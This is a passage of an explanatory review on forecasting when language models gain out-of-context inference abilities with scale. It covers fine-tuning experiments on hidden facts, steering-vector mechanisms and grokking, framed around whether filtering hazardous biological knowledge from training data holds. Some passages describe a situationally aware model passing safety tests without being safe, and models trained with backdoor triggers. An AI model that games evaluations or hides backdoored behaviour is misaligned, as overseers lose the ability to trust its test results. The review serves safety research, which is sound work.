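# Forecasting when implicit inference abilities appear as AI models scale

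## What does it mean for a model to infer something its training data never states?

Implicit inference is the ability of a language model to reach a conclusion that no document in its training data states, without writing out the reasoning. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and nearly everything it can report about the world comes from its training documents. Implicit inference lets it combine hints scattered across them. Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, out of a model by deleting the passages that contain it. This protects less if the model can infer the missing information from what remains. Larger models are often better at such inference than smaller ones, but researchers disagree about whether the improvement is gradual or sudden, and about how well anyone can predict it.

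### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a task or a manner of answering. Researchers also use it to insert made-up facts, because nobody can check every page of a pretraining collection, whereas they know exactly what the training data contains about facts they invented.

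Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. The process adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. For a text of n tokens, the usual loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero.

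Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For dense models, in which every parameter works on every token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate C ≈ 6NT, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $35,000 per model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's blog summary of that report. That is more than four thousand times as much compute, and a forecast based on cheap experiments has to extrapolate across this sort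 of gap.

The context window is the text a model can process at one time. The *Alignment Pretraining* models had a window of 2,048 tokens for most of their training, so 500 billion tokens of pretraining text made about 244 million separate windows. If two facts are in different windows, the model never processes them together and can combine them only through its parameters.

A model produces each token in one forward pass, in which the input goes once through a fixed sequence of layers. A model that answers immediately has little more than that one pass to work out its answer. A model that first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), gets a new pass for every token it writes and can use the earlier steps in its context window. A person monitoring the model can also read those steps. Answering without writing them is called "No-CoT".

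### Out-of-context reasoning

Researchers mostly discuss implicit inference as out-of-context reasoning. In a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Owain Evans (2026) uses the term when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context window. His example is the question of which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may reason in context, writing that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela. If the user tells the model to answer immediately and it replies only "Camilo José Cela", the reasoning was out of context.

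The model may instead have memorised the answer. Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure, and the best they can do is choose questions that hardly anyone would have written down. The Swift question is probably one of them.

Other papers define this ability differently. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use bare relations, testing whether a model that has seen a < b and b < c only in training gets a < c right. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mean the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even those with no causal link. Under their definition, a model that invents a falsehood by association uses the same ability as one that infers a truth. A result under one definition may therefore have little bearing on a claim that uses another.

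The term "out-of-context" comes from Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) adopted it and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. The researchers were worried about situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether it is currently being tested or used. A model with that awareness could recall a published description of a safety test and pass the test without being safe. They wanted to forecast when situational awareness would appear, so they looked for a component of it that they could already measure.

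Researchers invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned existing models on descriptions of these chatbots, but on no examples of their responses, and then prompted the models with a chatbot's name and a question. Given Pangolin's name, a model that used the description would answer an English question about the weather in German, although nothing in the prompt mentioned German.

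Berglund and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 (OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model) on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6%, against 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt gave only an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant" (Latent is a fictitious company). Some training documents linked Latent to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, so the model had to combine the two. The best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B, a much smaller model. These scores are low, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, and it is hard to see how they could have done that without combining the documents.

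Accuracy also rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families. But small models are worse at these tasks even when the instructions are in the prompt. Evans (2023) said in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* that, after a rough adjustment for this, out-of-context performance did not improve very much with scale. A good part of the increase may reflect larger models being better at antonyms and calling codes.

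*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later tested the opposite inference, from behaviour to name. After learning facts about fictitious chatbots, GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced example replies in its training data, at least for some behaviours. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. Two models are too few to show whether the ability grew gradually or jumped between them.

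### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

A model can get from scattered evidence to an answer by quite different routes.

A model can infer a hidden fact during training. In one experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris. The unstated fact is called the latent fact, and this kind of inference is called inductive out-of-context reasoning.

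A model can also chain facts it already has when it answers a question. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a multi-hop question because the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Doing this without written steps is also implicit inference. The Taylor Swift question and the harder version of the chatbot test are other examples.

Alternatively, the model can write "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono" and take the answer from that sentence. This is chain-of-thought reasoning, the ability behind most headlines about models that solve hard problems.

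Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts they learned separately, with and without writing out the steps. They made up 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so the combined question is in which city Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models on the individual facts and, for 450 of the pairs, on the combined questions too. They kept the other 243 combined questions for the test. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They answered most of the new combined questions correctly when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

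One possible explanation for the failure is the order in which the model's layers store the facts. A forward pass runs in one direction, and the model has to look up Lennon before it can look up Lennon's spouse. If the first fact is stored in a later layer than the second, the pass has already gone past the second fact by the time the model finds the first. But facts stored at random would fall in the right order about half the time, which predicts an accuracy of around 50%, and the models performed at chance. Balesni and colleagues then forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the models still failed. They succeeded only when the two facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one of them was a real fact learned in pretraining. The researchers therefore warn against treating the failure as a fundamental limit,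 since the artificial set-up may explain much of it. Evans adds in the primer that recent models are much better at multi-hop reasoning than the GPT-3 used in the 2023 experiments.

Training on written reasoning also corrects the model at every step. If the training data gives only the answer, the loss is the same whether the model chained two facts or memorised the result. Written reasoning can therefore improve much faster than the ability to chain facts without writing out the steps.

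Chaining premises at answer time also differs from inferring a conclusion during training. In the 2023 talk, Evans imagined a conclusion that depends on a hundred premises. A model is very unlikely to retrieve a hundred premises one after another while answering, but it might have already combined them during training, in which case it only has to retrieve the conclusion. Whether training combines the premises probably depends on whether doing so helps with prediction. Placing City 50337 at Paris makes every distance in the training set easier to predict, so lowering the loss favours that inference, but joining Swift's birth year to a list of laureates makes hardly any document easier to predict.

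The curve for one implicit inference ability is therefore a poor guide to the curve for another. Evans's talk also covered the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" cannot, from that sentence alone, say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. In tests with invented celebrities, models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters gave the right name no more probability than a random one. A forecast of reversals based on the rising chatbot curve from the same year would have been badly wrong.

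### The failure point of filtering

Suppose a developer deletes every statement of some hazardous fact from the training data. Most frontier laboratories do a basic form of this data filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which uses biological threats as the test case, describes the aim as a model with much less of the unwanted knowledge and about as much general knowledge as before. But the remaining data may still contain implicit evidence about the deleted fact. *Connecting the Dots* gives the example of standard laboratory protocols, each harmless on its own. The developer cannot easily delete those too, because a model without ordinary biology would be of little use.

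Deletion can work when no such evidence remains, as another experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows. They trained two copies of LLaMA-7B by trial and error to write film reviews, with a small reward for a positive tone and a reward ten times larger for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. One copy had earlier trained on the descriptions of the German-speaking Pangolin, and after 500 training steps it was answering in German 88% of the time. The researchers had removed those descriptions from the other copy's training data, and that copy never found the large reward. But nothing else in its fine-tuning data suggested that Pangolin spoke German, whereas real training collections contain many such clues.

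The failure point of filtering is the scale at which a model trained only on filtered data can reliably answer questions about what the filter removed. Let A(C) be the share of these questions that such a model answers correctly after training with compute C. For a chosen reliability threshold τ, the failure point is the smallest C from which A(C) stays at or above τ.

A model can also supply the missing fact because the filter failed to remove it from the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of early language models that knew some basic French, although their training data had seemed to contain none, and notes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. A test of the failure point has to distinguish such leaks from inference. It also has to specify whether the model may write out its reasoning, since a strong reasoner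 could derive the fact in writing without having inferred it during training.

### What a forecast has to contain

A usable forecast of the failure point, or of any ability, requires a measurable quantity. Berglund and colleagues wanted one that varies smoothly with model size, so that it can be measured even in small models. Such a quantity is hard to find. Their own chatbot score, for example, depends on both the model's inference and its skill at carrying out the task.

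A forecast needs a measure of scale. It could use parameters, training tokens or compute, but these are not interchangeable. By the 6NT formula, doubling the parameters and halving the tokens leaves compute unchanged, but training on half as much text could matter a good deal for an inference that draws on scattered hints. Training methods also improve, so some forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

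The threshold depends on how the answer will be used. An accuracy of 17%, or about one right answer in six, may be enough for someone who can ask repeatedly and check each reply, but it may be nearly worthless to someone who cannot tell which replies are right.

Finally, the choice of threshold affects the forecast's error range. In an invented example, a score starts at 17% and is forecast to gain 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. It would reach 50% after 3.3 such increases and 90% after 7.3. If the true gain is 12 points, the forecast overestimates the compute needed to reach 50% by a factor of about 3.5, and to reach 90% by a factor of about 16. This example assumes a perfectly straight line, which real abilities may not follow. A forecaster who gives a single figure, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, leaves out the error range, which a developer most needs for planning. A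 developer can plan around a forecast of "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with 80% probability", and other people can score it afterwards.

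## Can models piece together a fact from evidence scattered across documents?

Models can do this, at least when the missing fact is simple and the training data contains thousands of clues to it. The main evidence is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024), which fine-tuned models on five datasets that gave only indirect evidence of certain facts, then asked the models about those facts. Researchers know much less about how the ability changes with model size, because hardly anyone has measured it.

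### How the experiments hide a fact

Each task starts from a latent fact, z. One procedure, φ_T, turns z into training documents, and another, φ_E, turns it into test questions:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

In the city task, z is the identity of City 50337, and the model is asked questions such as which country the city is in. These questions differ in form from the training documents, so training the model to predict distances does not directly train it to answer them. As in other tests of out-of-context reasoning, the prompt contains none of the training documents.

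| Task | Example of a latent fact | What one document contains | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Its distance or direction from another city | What country is it in? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | The result of one flip | Would you bet 25 or 75 on heads? |
| Functions | A function with a random name divides by 3 and rounds down | One or two calls to such functions and the printed result | What does the function compute? |
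| Mixture of Functions | The data comes from x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Which functions are in use? |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | Whether a sum of several variables is odd or even | What is the value of X2? |

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. They reworded the documents in many ways, since earlier work had found that paraphrases help. They did not train the models on the test questions, with one exception in the Functions task.

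A model might give the right answer without having learned the fact. When asked which city a code stands for, it may answer Paris because Paris is famous. The model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline because it often refuses to answer such questions, which artificially lowers its score. For most questions, the researchers therefore used a harder baseline, in which they kept the correct answer fixed and swapped the name in the question. If a model writes "x + 14" just as often for other functions as for the one that adds 14, it has learned nothing about that function. With 19 functions, a model that picks a definition at random scores 1/19, or about 5%.

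### What the models inferred

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and GPT-3.5 trained on 5,045 statements about each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no document revealed a hidden city by placing it near a known one. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 km, which kept the model from matching the distances to figures it had memorised in pretraining. The ten fine-tuned models correctly named the city a code stood for 56% of the time on average, without being given any options. Guessing at random among the five cities would have scored about 20%. The models also assigned 57% probability to the right local dish when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

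The set-up made this easier than it sounds. Every prompt stated that the codes stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. An obscure technical detail is probably closer in difficulty to Ankara than to Paris.

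The coin task is the clearest evidence that training can pool many documents. Half of the models trained on biased coins that favoured one side 70% of the time, and the other half on coins that favoured it 80% of the time. Each document contained a single flip, which is almost no evidence either way. After n flips, the expected number of heads differs by only 0.1n between a 70% coin and an 80% coin, while the random variation in that number grows with √n. A standard approximation for the number of flips needed is

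√n ≈ k [√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)] / (0.8 − 0.7)

where k is 1.28 for 90% reliability. This gives n ≈ 121. An exact calculation by Treutlein and colleagues gives 122 flips, or 200 for 95% reliability.

When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favoured 0.8. But the models trained on 0.8 coins favoured it more strongly, and from this difference the researchers could correctly sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The parameters therefore contained the information, although a user who asked the question would usually have got the same answer from either group of models. The models also exaggerated the biases, for reasons the researchers do not know. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in the training data, they predicted heads with a probability above 90%.

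In the parity task, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable 80% probability on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Each document reported only whether a sum of four, five or six variables from a set of eight was odd or even. In principle, eight independent sums are enough to work out all eight variables, but the problem is hard for learning algorithms. The task is a little easier than it looks, because a variable could appear more than once in a sum. A variable that appears twice has no effect on whether the sum is odd or even, and about 18% of the five-term sums reduce to a single variable in this way. A model that can do the cancelling can get that variable's value from one document.

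Results on the function task varied widely between functions. GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, and a separate run succeeded even with large constants, such as x + 883, that were probably rare in its pretraining data. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, though that function looks just as easy, and often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The models could also find an input that would produce a given output, even though they had trained in only one direction. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because a model that has identified the function can use what it already knows about inverting subtraction.

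Combining two inferred functions was much harder. The models could not do it until the researchers gave them practice at combining eight of the 19 functions. They then exceeded the baseline on the remaining functions by 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs. Training had already stored each function in the models' parameters, so this is weak evidence that models can draw further conclusions from facts they have inferred.

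The weakest results came from the mixture task, in which nothing in the data had a name. In each run the researchers picked two of five functions, and every document contained three inputs and their outputs from one of the two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but the test required it to select exactly those two functions from a list of five. It beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms, even when each question began with a training prompt whose answers were blanked out, which the researchers had found to help. A name such as "City 50337" gives the model something to attach the inferred fact to, and real documents that hint at a missing fact may not provide one.

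One experiment suggests that the models did most of the inference during training, rather than by recalling a few memorised documents when questioned. The researchers put up to 200 training documents directly into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and asked for an immediate answer. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. If a model cannot infer the fact from documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from documents it has to recall first. The comparison is uneven, however, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents. Evans's primer, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, describes inference during training as the model learning a way to compress the data.

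### Fine-tuning as one added vector

Training a model to predict distances can teach it what people eat in a city, possibly because the training works like steering. For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, or vector, and these vectors are called activations. Researchers can steer a model toward a concept, such as caution, by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning on several tasks of this kind is nearly equivalent to adding such a vector.

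They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and repeated the city and function tasks along with two tasks about risk-taking. Their fine-tuning method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a layer's original weight matrix W alone and trains two small matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to

Wx + BAx

The added part, BAx, can differ from token to token, and in these experiments it could draw on up to 64 independent directions. The researchers trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded the added part for 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along one line, so LoRA had learned to add much the same vector whatever the text was about.

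They then extracted this vector and added it to the original model without LoRA. The vector produced the same kind of inference on the function 3x + 2, though less reliably. They also trained single vectors from scratch, which did as well as LoRA or better on the city and function tasks and on one of the risk tasks. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name.

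They hypothesize that the original model already represents Tokyo in its activations and has the mechanisms for answering questions about it. Training on distances would then only need to produce a vector that makes the code name trigger that representation, which would make everything the model knows about Tokyo available through the new name. This would explain how a model trained on distances can answer questions about food.

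"Pointing at London" is a loose description of what the vector does. If the vector simply turned "City 12345" into "London", it should resemble the difference between the model's activations for the two names, but the similarity was very low. Training the same function again from a different random start also gave noticeably different vectors, so many vectors seem to lead to the right answers.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the city experiment only partly resembles data filtering. Paris appeared many thousands of times in GPT-3.5's pretraining data, and fine-tuning attached a new name to a concept the model already had. After filtering, a model may lack the concept, or at least its important details, so an added vector would have no existing concept to point to. The result for x + 883 suggests that models can also infer unfamiliar facts if these are simple combinations of familiar parts.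 How well filtering works therefore depends a good deal on how many dangerous facts are like that.

### How training can fill in a missing implication

Huang and colleagues studied a simpler inference and could therefore analyse it mathematically. Some fictitious people in their training data live in Paris and speak French. For others, the data includes only the city, and the researchers tested whether the model concludes that they speak French too.

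Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could usually piece together a fact from scattered evidence. The researchers gave the models two facts, one of them a language, for 20% of the people. For the rest, the models ranked the correct language first or very close to first. They also learned associations that made no sense, such as between a sport and a kind of music, though less reliably. As few as four people with both facts were enough for the models to learn each pairing.

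To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single attention layer. Two of its matrices, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, affect the result only through their product, W_O W_Vᵀ. Theorists often replace the pair with one matrix, because both versions can represent the same functions. In the experiment, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two separate matrices inferred the missing implications.

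The reason is that many different matrices fit the training data perfectly, and the two versions settle on different ones. Training a single matrix leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Training two matrices leads to the one with the smallest sum of singular values, which are numbers that measure how strong each independent pattern in a matrix is. That favours matrices in which rows share the same few patterns. An invented example with two people makes the difference visible:

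| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data fixes three of the scores at 1 and leaves x free. The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's French. The square of the sum of the singular values is 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|, which is smallest at x = 1, where Raul's row is the same as Ana's.

For the full problem, Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the margin, which is the amount by which the correct implication outscores any wrong one:

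margin ≥ min{√(m_train / m_test), 1}

Here m_train is the number of people per city for whom the data gives both facts, and m_test is the number for whom it gives only the city. If the data gives both facts for 20% of people, the margin is at least √(20/80) = 0.5, and at 1% it is at least 0.1. A few examples of a connection are therefore enough for the model to extend it to everyone else, whether or not the connection is real.

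The proof covers one simplified layer with fixed attention, and deep models may behave differently. The inference is also easier than the one in *Connecting the Dots*, because some of Huang's documents explicitly pair Paris with French by describing people who have both, while no document in the city task pairs City 50337 with Paris.

### Traits that the examples only imply

Models can also infer a pattern in their own training. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure", according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). In another of their experiments, a model was trained to choose the riskier of two options, with neither labelled as risky, and could afterwards describe itself as a risk-taker. *Out-of-Context Abduction* groups this with the hidden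 cities and functions as inductive out-of-context reasoning, because in each case the model infers a common pattern from many observations.

A model can also apply the inferred trait in situations that its training examples didn't cover. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The paper's abstract (reproduced in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*) also mentions a dataset of 90 biographical details that are individually harmless but together fit one notorious historical figure.

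These results are weak evidence that a model could infer a missing technical fact. Every risky choice in the training data pushes the model toward more risk, so it can learn the trait by accumulating those pushes. The city task instead requires the model to combine different pieces of evidence, because the distances to Sydney and Santiago identify Paris only when taken together.

The mechanism is probably simpler too. For risk-taking, Wang and colleagues could add their vector just before every answer, whatever the scenario. Some of the vectors were also readable. The one for safe behaviour made "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages more likely, but the vectors for cities and functions had no such obvious meaning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that other models can describe a learned trait even when fine-tuning has trained only one constant vector.

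A model's description of a trait can also be approximately right. A model that calls itself "bold" has learned what the risky choices had in common, but if the function is x + 5, an answer of x + 3 is wrong. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern with the coins, learning which side a coin favoured but failing to tell a biased coin from a fair one when asked. Many dangerous technical facts are more like the constant in x + 5, because an approximate answer is of little use.

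More complicated traits are harder to infer. Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor that made them take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and some of these models could report that they had a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma, the model learned the conditional behaviour almost perfectly but failed the questions about whether it had a backdoor, scoring below the original model.

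### Does the ability grow with scale?

GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the opposite order, but this is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the main text and the detailed results. GPT-4 predicted distances with an error of about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. This may explain some of its lead on the cities task. On the other three tasks, the two models fitted the training data about equally well, so GPT-4 must have been better at using what it had learned.

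GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 does not establish that the ability grows with scale. OpenAI has not published the designs of the two models, and its fine-tuning service may treat them differently. The researchers also chose their training settings using only GPT-3.5, which would tend to understate GPT-4's lead. Two models of unknown size do not provide a scaling curve to extrapolate.

GPT-4 may not have been better at the inference itself. The two models did equally well on questions that asked for the exact bias of a coin. GPT-4 did better on questions that required using the bias, such as how much to bet, and at telling biased coins from fair ones. Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of the gap to better general reasoning. The 2023 chatbot experiments had the same problem.

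The paper makes one comparison within a single model family, repeating the parity task on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Both beat the baseline. The smaller model was better at stating the value of a variable, which is the most direct measure of the inference, while the larger model was better at using the value inside a short program.

Treutlein and colleagues asked for a careful study of one model family, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. The newest model with published results on the city and function tasks appears to be Gemma 3 12B, and Wang and colleagues tested only that size. Any claim that inductive out-of-context reasoning improves or worsens with scale is an extrapolation from two pairs of models or from a different ability.

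*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that two related abilities scaled differently in small transformers of several widths and depths. Larger models were consistently better at compositional reasoning, which means combining known relations. Models of width 64 almost never learned analogical reasoning, which means carrying a relation over to new items. Models of width 128 and 256 often did, but at width 512 it became harder to learn again. Analogical reasoning was also much more sensitive to training settings. If inferring latent facts behaves like analogical reasoning, a trend measured on a few small models with one set of training settings could be badly misleading.

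The two proposed mechanisms lead to different expectations about scale, although neither group of researchers made a forecast. If fine-tuning attaches names to existing concepts, what a model can infer depends on which concepts it already has. Larger models presumably represent rare things more distinctly, so one of them might tell Ankara from Istanbul where GPT-3.5 could not. A single fact could then become inferable suddenly, once its concept is distinct enough, while the average over thousands of facts rises gradually. Researchers could test this by hiding cities of very different fame and checking whether larger models in the same family can identify less famous ones.

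The analysis by Huang and colleagues gives no reason to expect a threshold in model size. Its bound depends only on the proportion of examples that contain both facts, and the one-layer model still generalised when its two matrices had an inner dimension of just 4. Models of every size have separate value and output matrices. This suggests that developers should watch the training data more closely than the parameter count, because even a few documents that openly state the dangerous connection could be enough for a model to generalise it. But the analysis covers only the kind of association they studied, and is weak evidence about facts that no document states.

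A scaling study would also have to account for the fine-tuning method. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer of Gemma, the model did very badly on the test questions for cities and functions, but the same model clearly succeeded when they applied it to one well-chosen layer, probably because it overfitted less. If a method suits large models better than small ones, the scaling curve will partly reflect the method as well as the models' size.

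All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, but a developer who filters data needs to know what happens in pretraining. Nobody seems to have tested inductive inference there. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled what their models saw in pretraining, but they studied multi-hop questions. Treutlein and colleagues thought inference could be harder in real pretraining, because the clues to a fact are scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents, or easier, because the clues are much more varied than thousands of distances stated in the same few phrasings.

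## Can such an ability appear suddenly during training?

Such an ability can appear suddenly, at least in small models that train for a long time on the same small dataset. These models can memorise their training examples early, do badly on new examples for a long time afterwards, and then become almost perfect at them. Researchers call this late rise grokking. Small models have learned to combine two stored facts in this way, which makes grokking relevant to implicit inference. The evidence from ordinary pretraining is weaker, and a sudden improvement while one model trains does not necessarily mean there will be a sudden improvement between smaller and larger models.

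### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 equals 3. Their best-known experiment used division modulo 97, where the answer to x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. They trained the model on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest. They presented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to work out how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

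The model had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It got almost all the training equations right within 1,000 training steps. It hardly improved on the test equations until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the model could only memorise.

This run was an extreme case. The researchers left out weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters toward zero during training, to show how late the rise can come. The delay also depended heavily on the amount of data. In another task, where the training set held 25–30% of the equations, each percentage point removed made the median time to generalise 40–50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and test equations rose roughly together.

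Researchers can also create or remove grokking by changing the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic-like tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that changing the size of the parameters at the start of training is enough to switch grokking on or off. A sudden rise in ability therefore reflects the training method as well as the task.

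### Hidden progress before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took a network apart to find out what it was doing before the jump. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted the training pairs, but it got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

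The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It then combines them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

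where the αₖ are fixed weights. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always get a cosine of 0.998. The network used five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well on one of them generally scores badly on others. When the researchers removed any of the five from the output, the predictions got clearly worse. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

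Once they knew these frequencies, the researchers could measure memorisation and rotation separately at each point in training. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the rotation method starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed, so it stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

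| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation. The rotation circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the loss on new pairs barely moved. That loss dropped suddenly afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which were redundant because the rotation circuit gave the same answers with smaller parameters. These networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint, although the division network of Power and colleagues eventually generalised without one.

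Nanda and colleagues describe restricted loss and excluded loss as progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly, precede a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 in work on sparse parities. In a sparse parity task, a network is given a string of random bits and must predict whether the sum of a few of them is odd or even, with no indication of which few. A network that has identified all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than chance, so its accuracy does not reflect partial progress. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, Barak's group proved that training would amplify a particular mechanism and used that to define a progress measure. Because the measure came from theory, they did not have to analyse a trained network first, but few tasks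 are simple enough for such a proof.

### Combining two stored facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a model can combine facts stored in its parameters, which is closer than arithmetic to inferring facts about the world. (This is a different group from the one that studied added vectors.) They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 atomic facts of the kind "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 atomic facts and on many inferred facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which follow from two atomic facts. They then tested the model on inferred facts they had left out of the training data.

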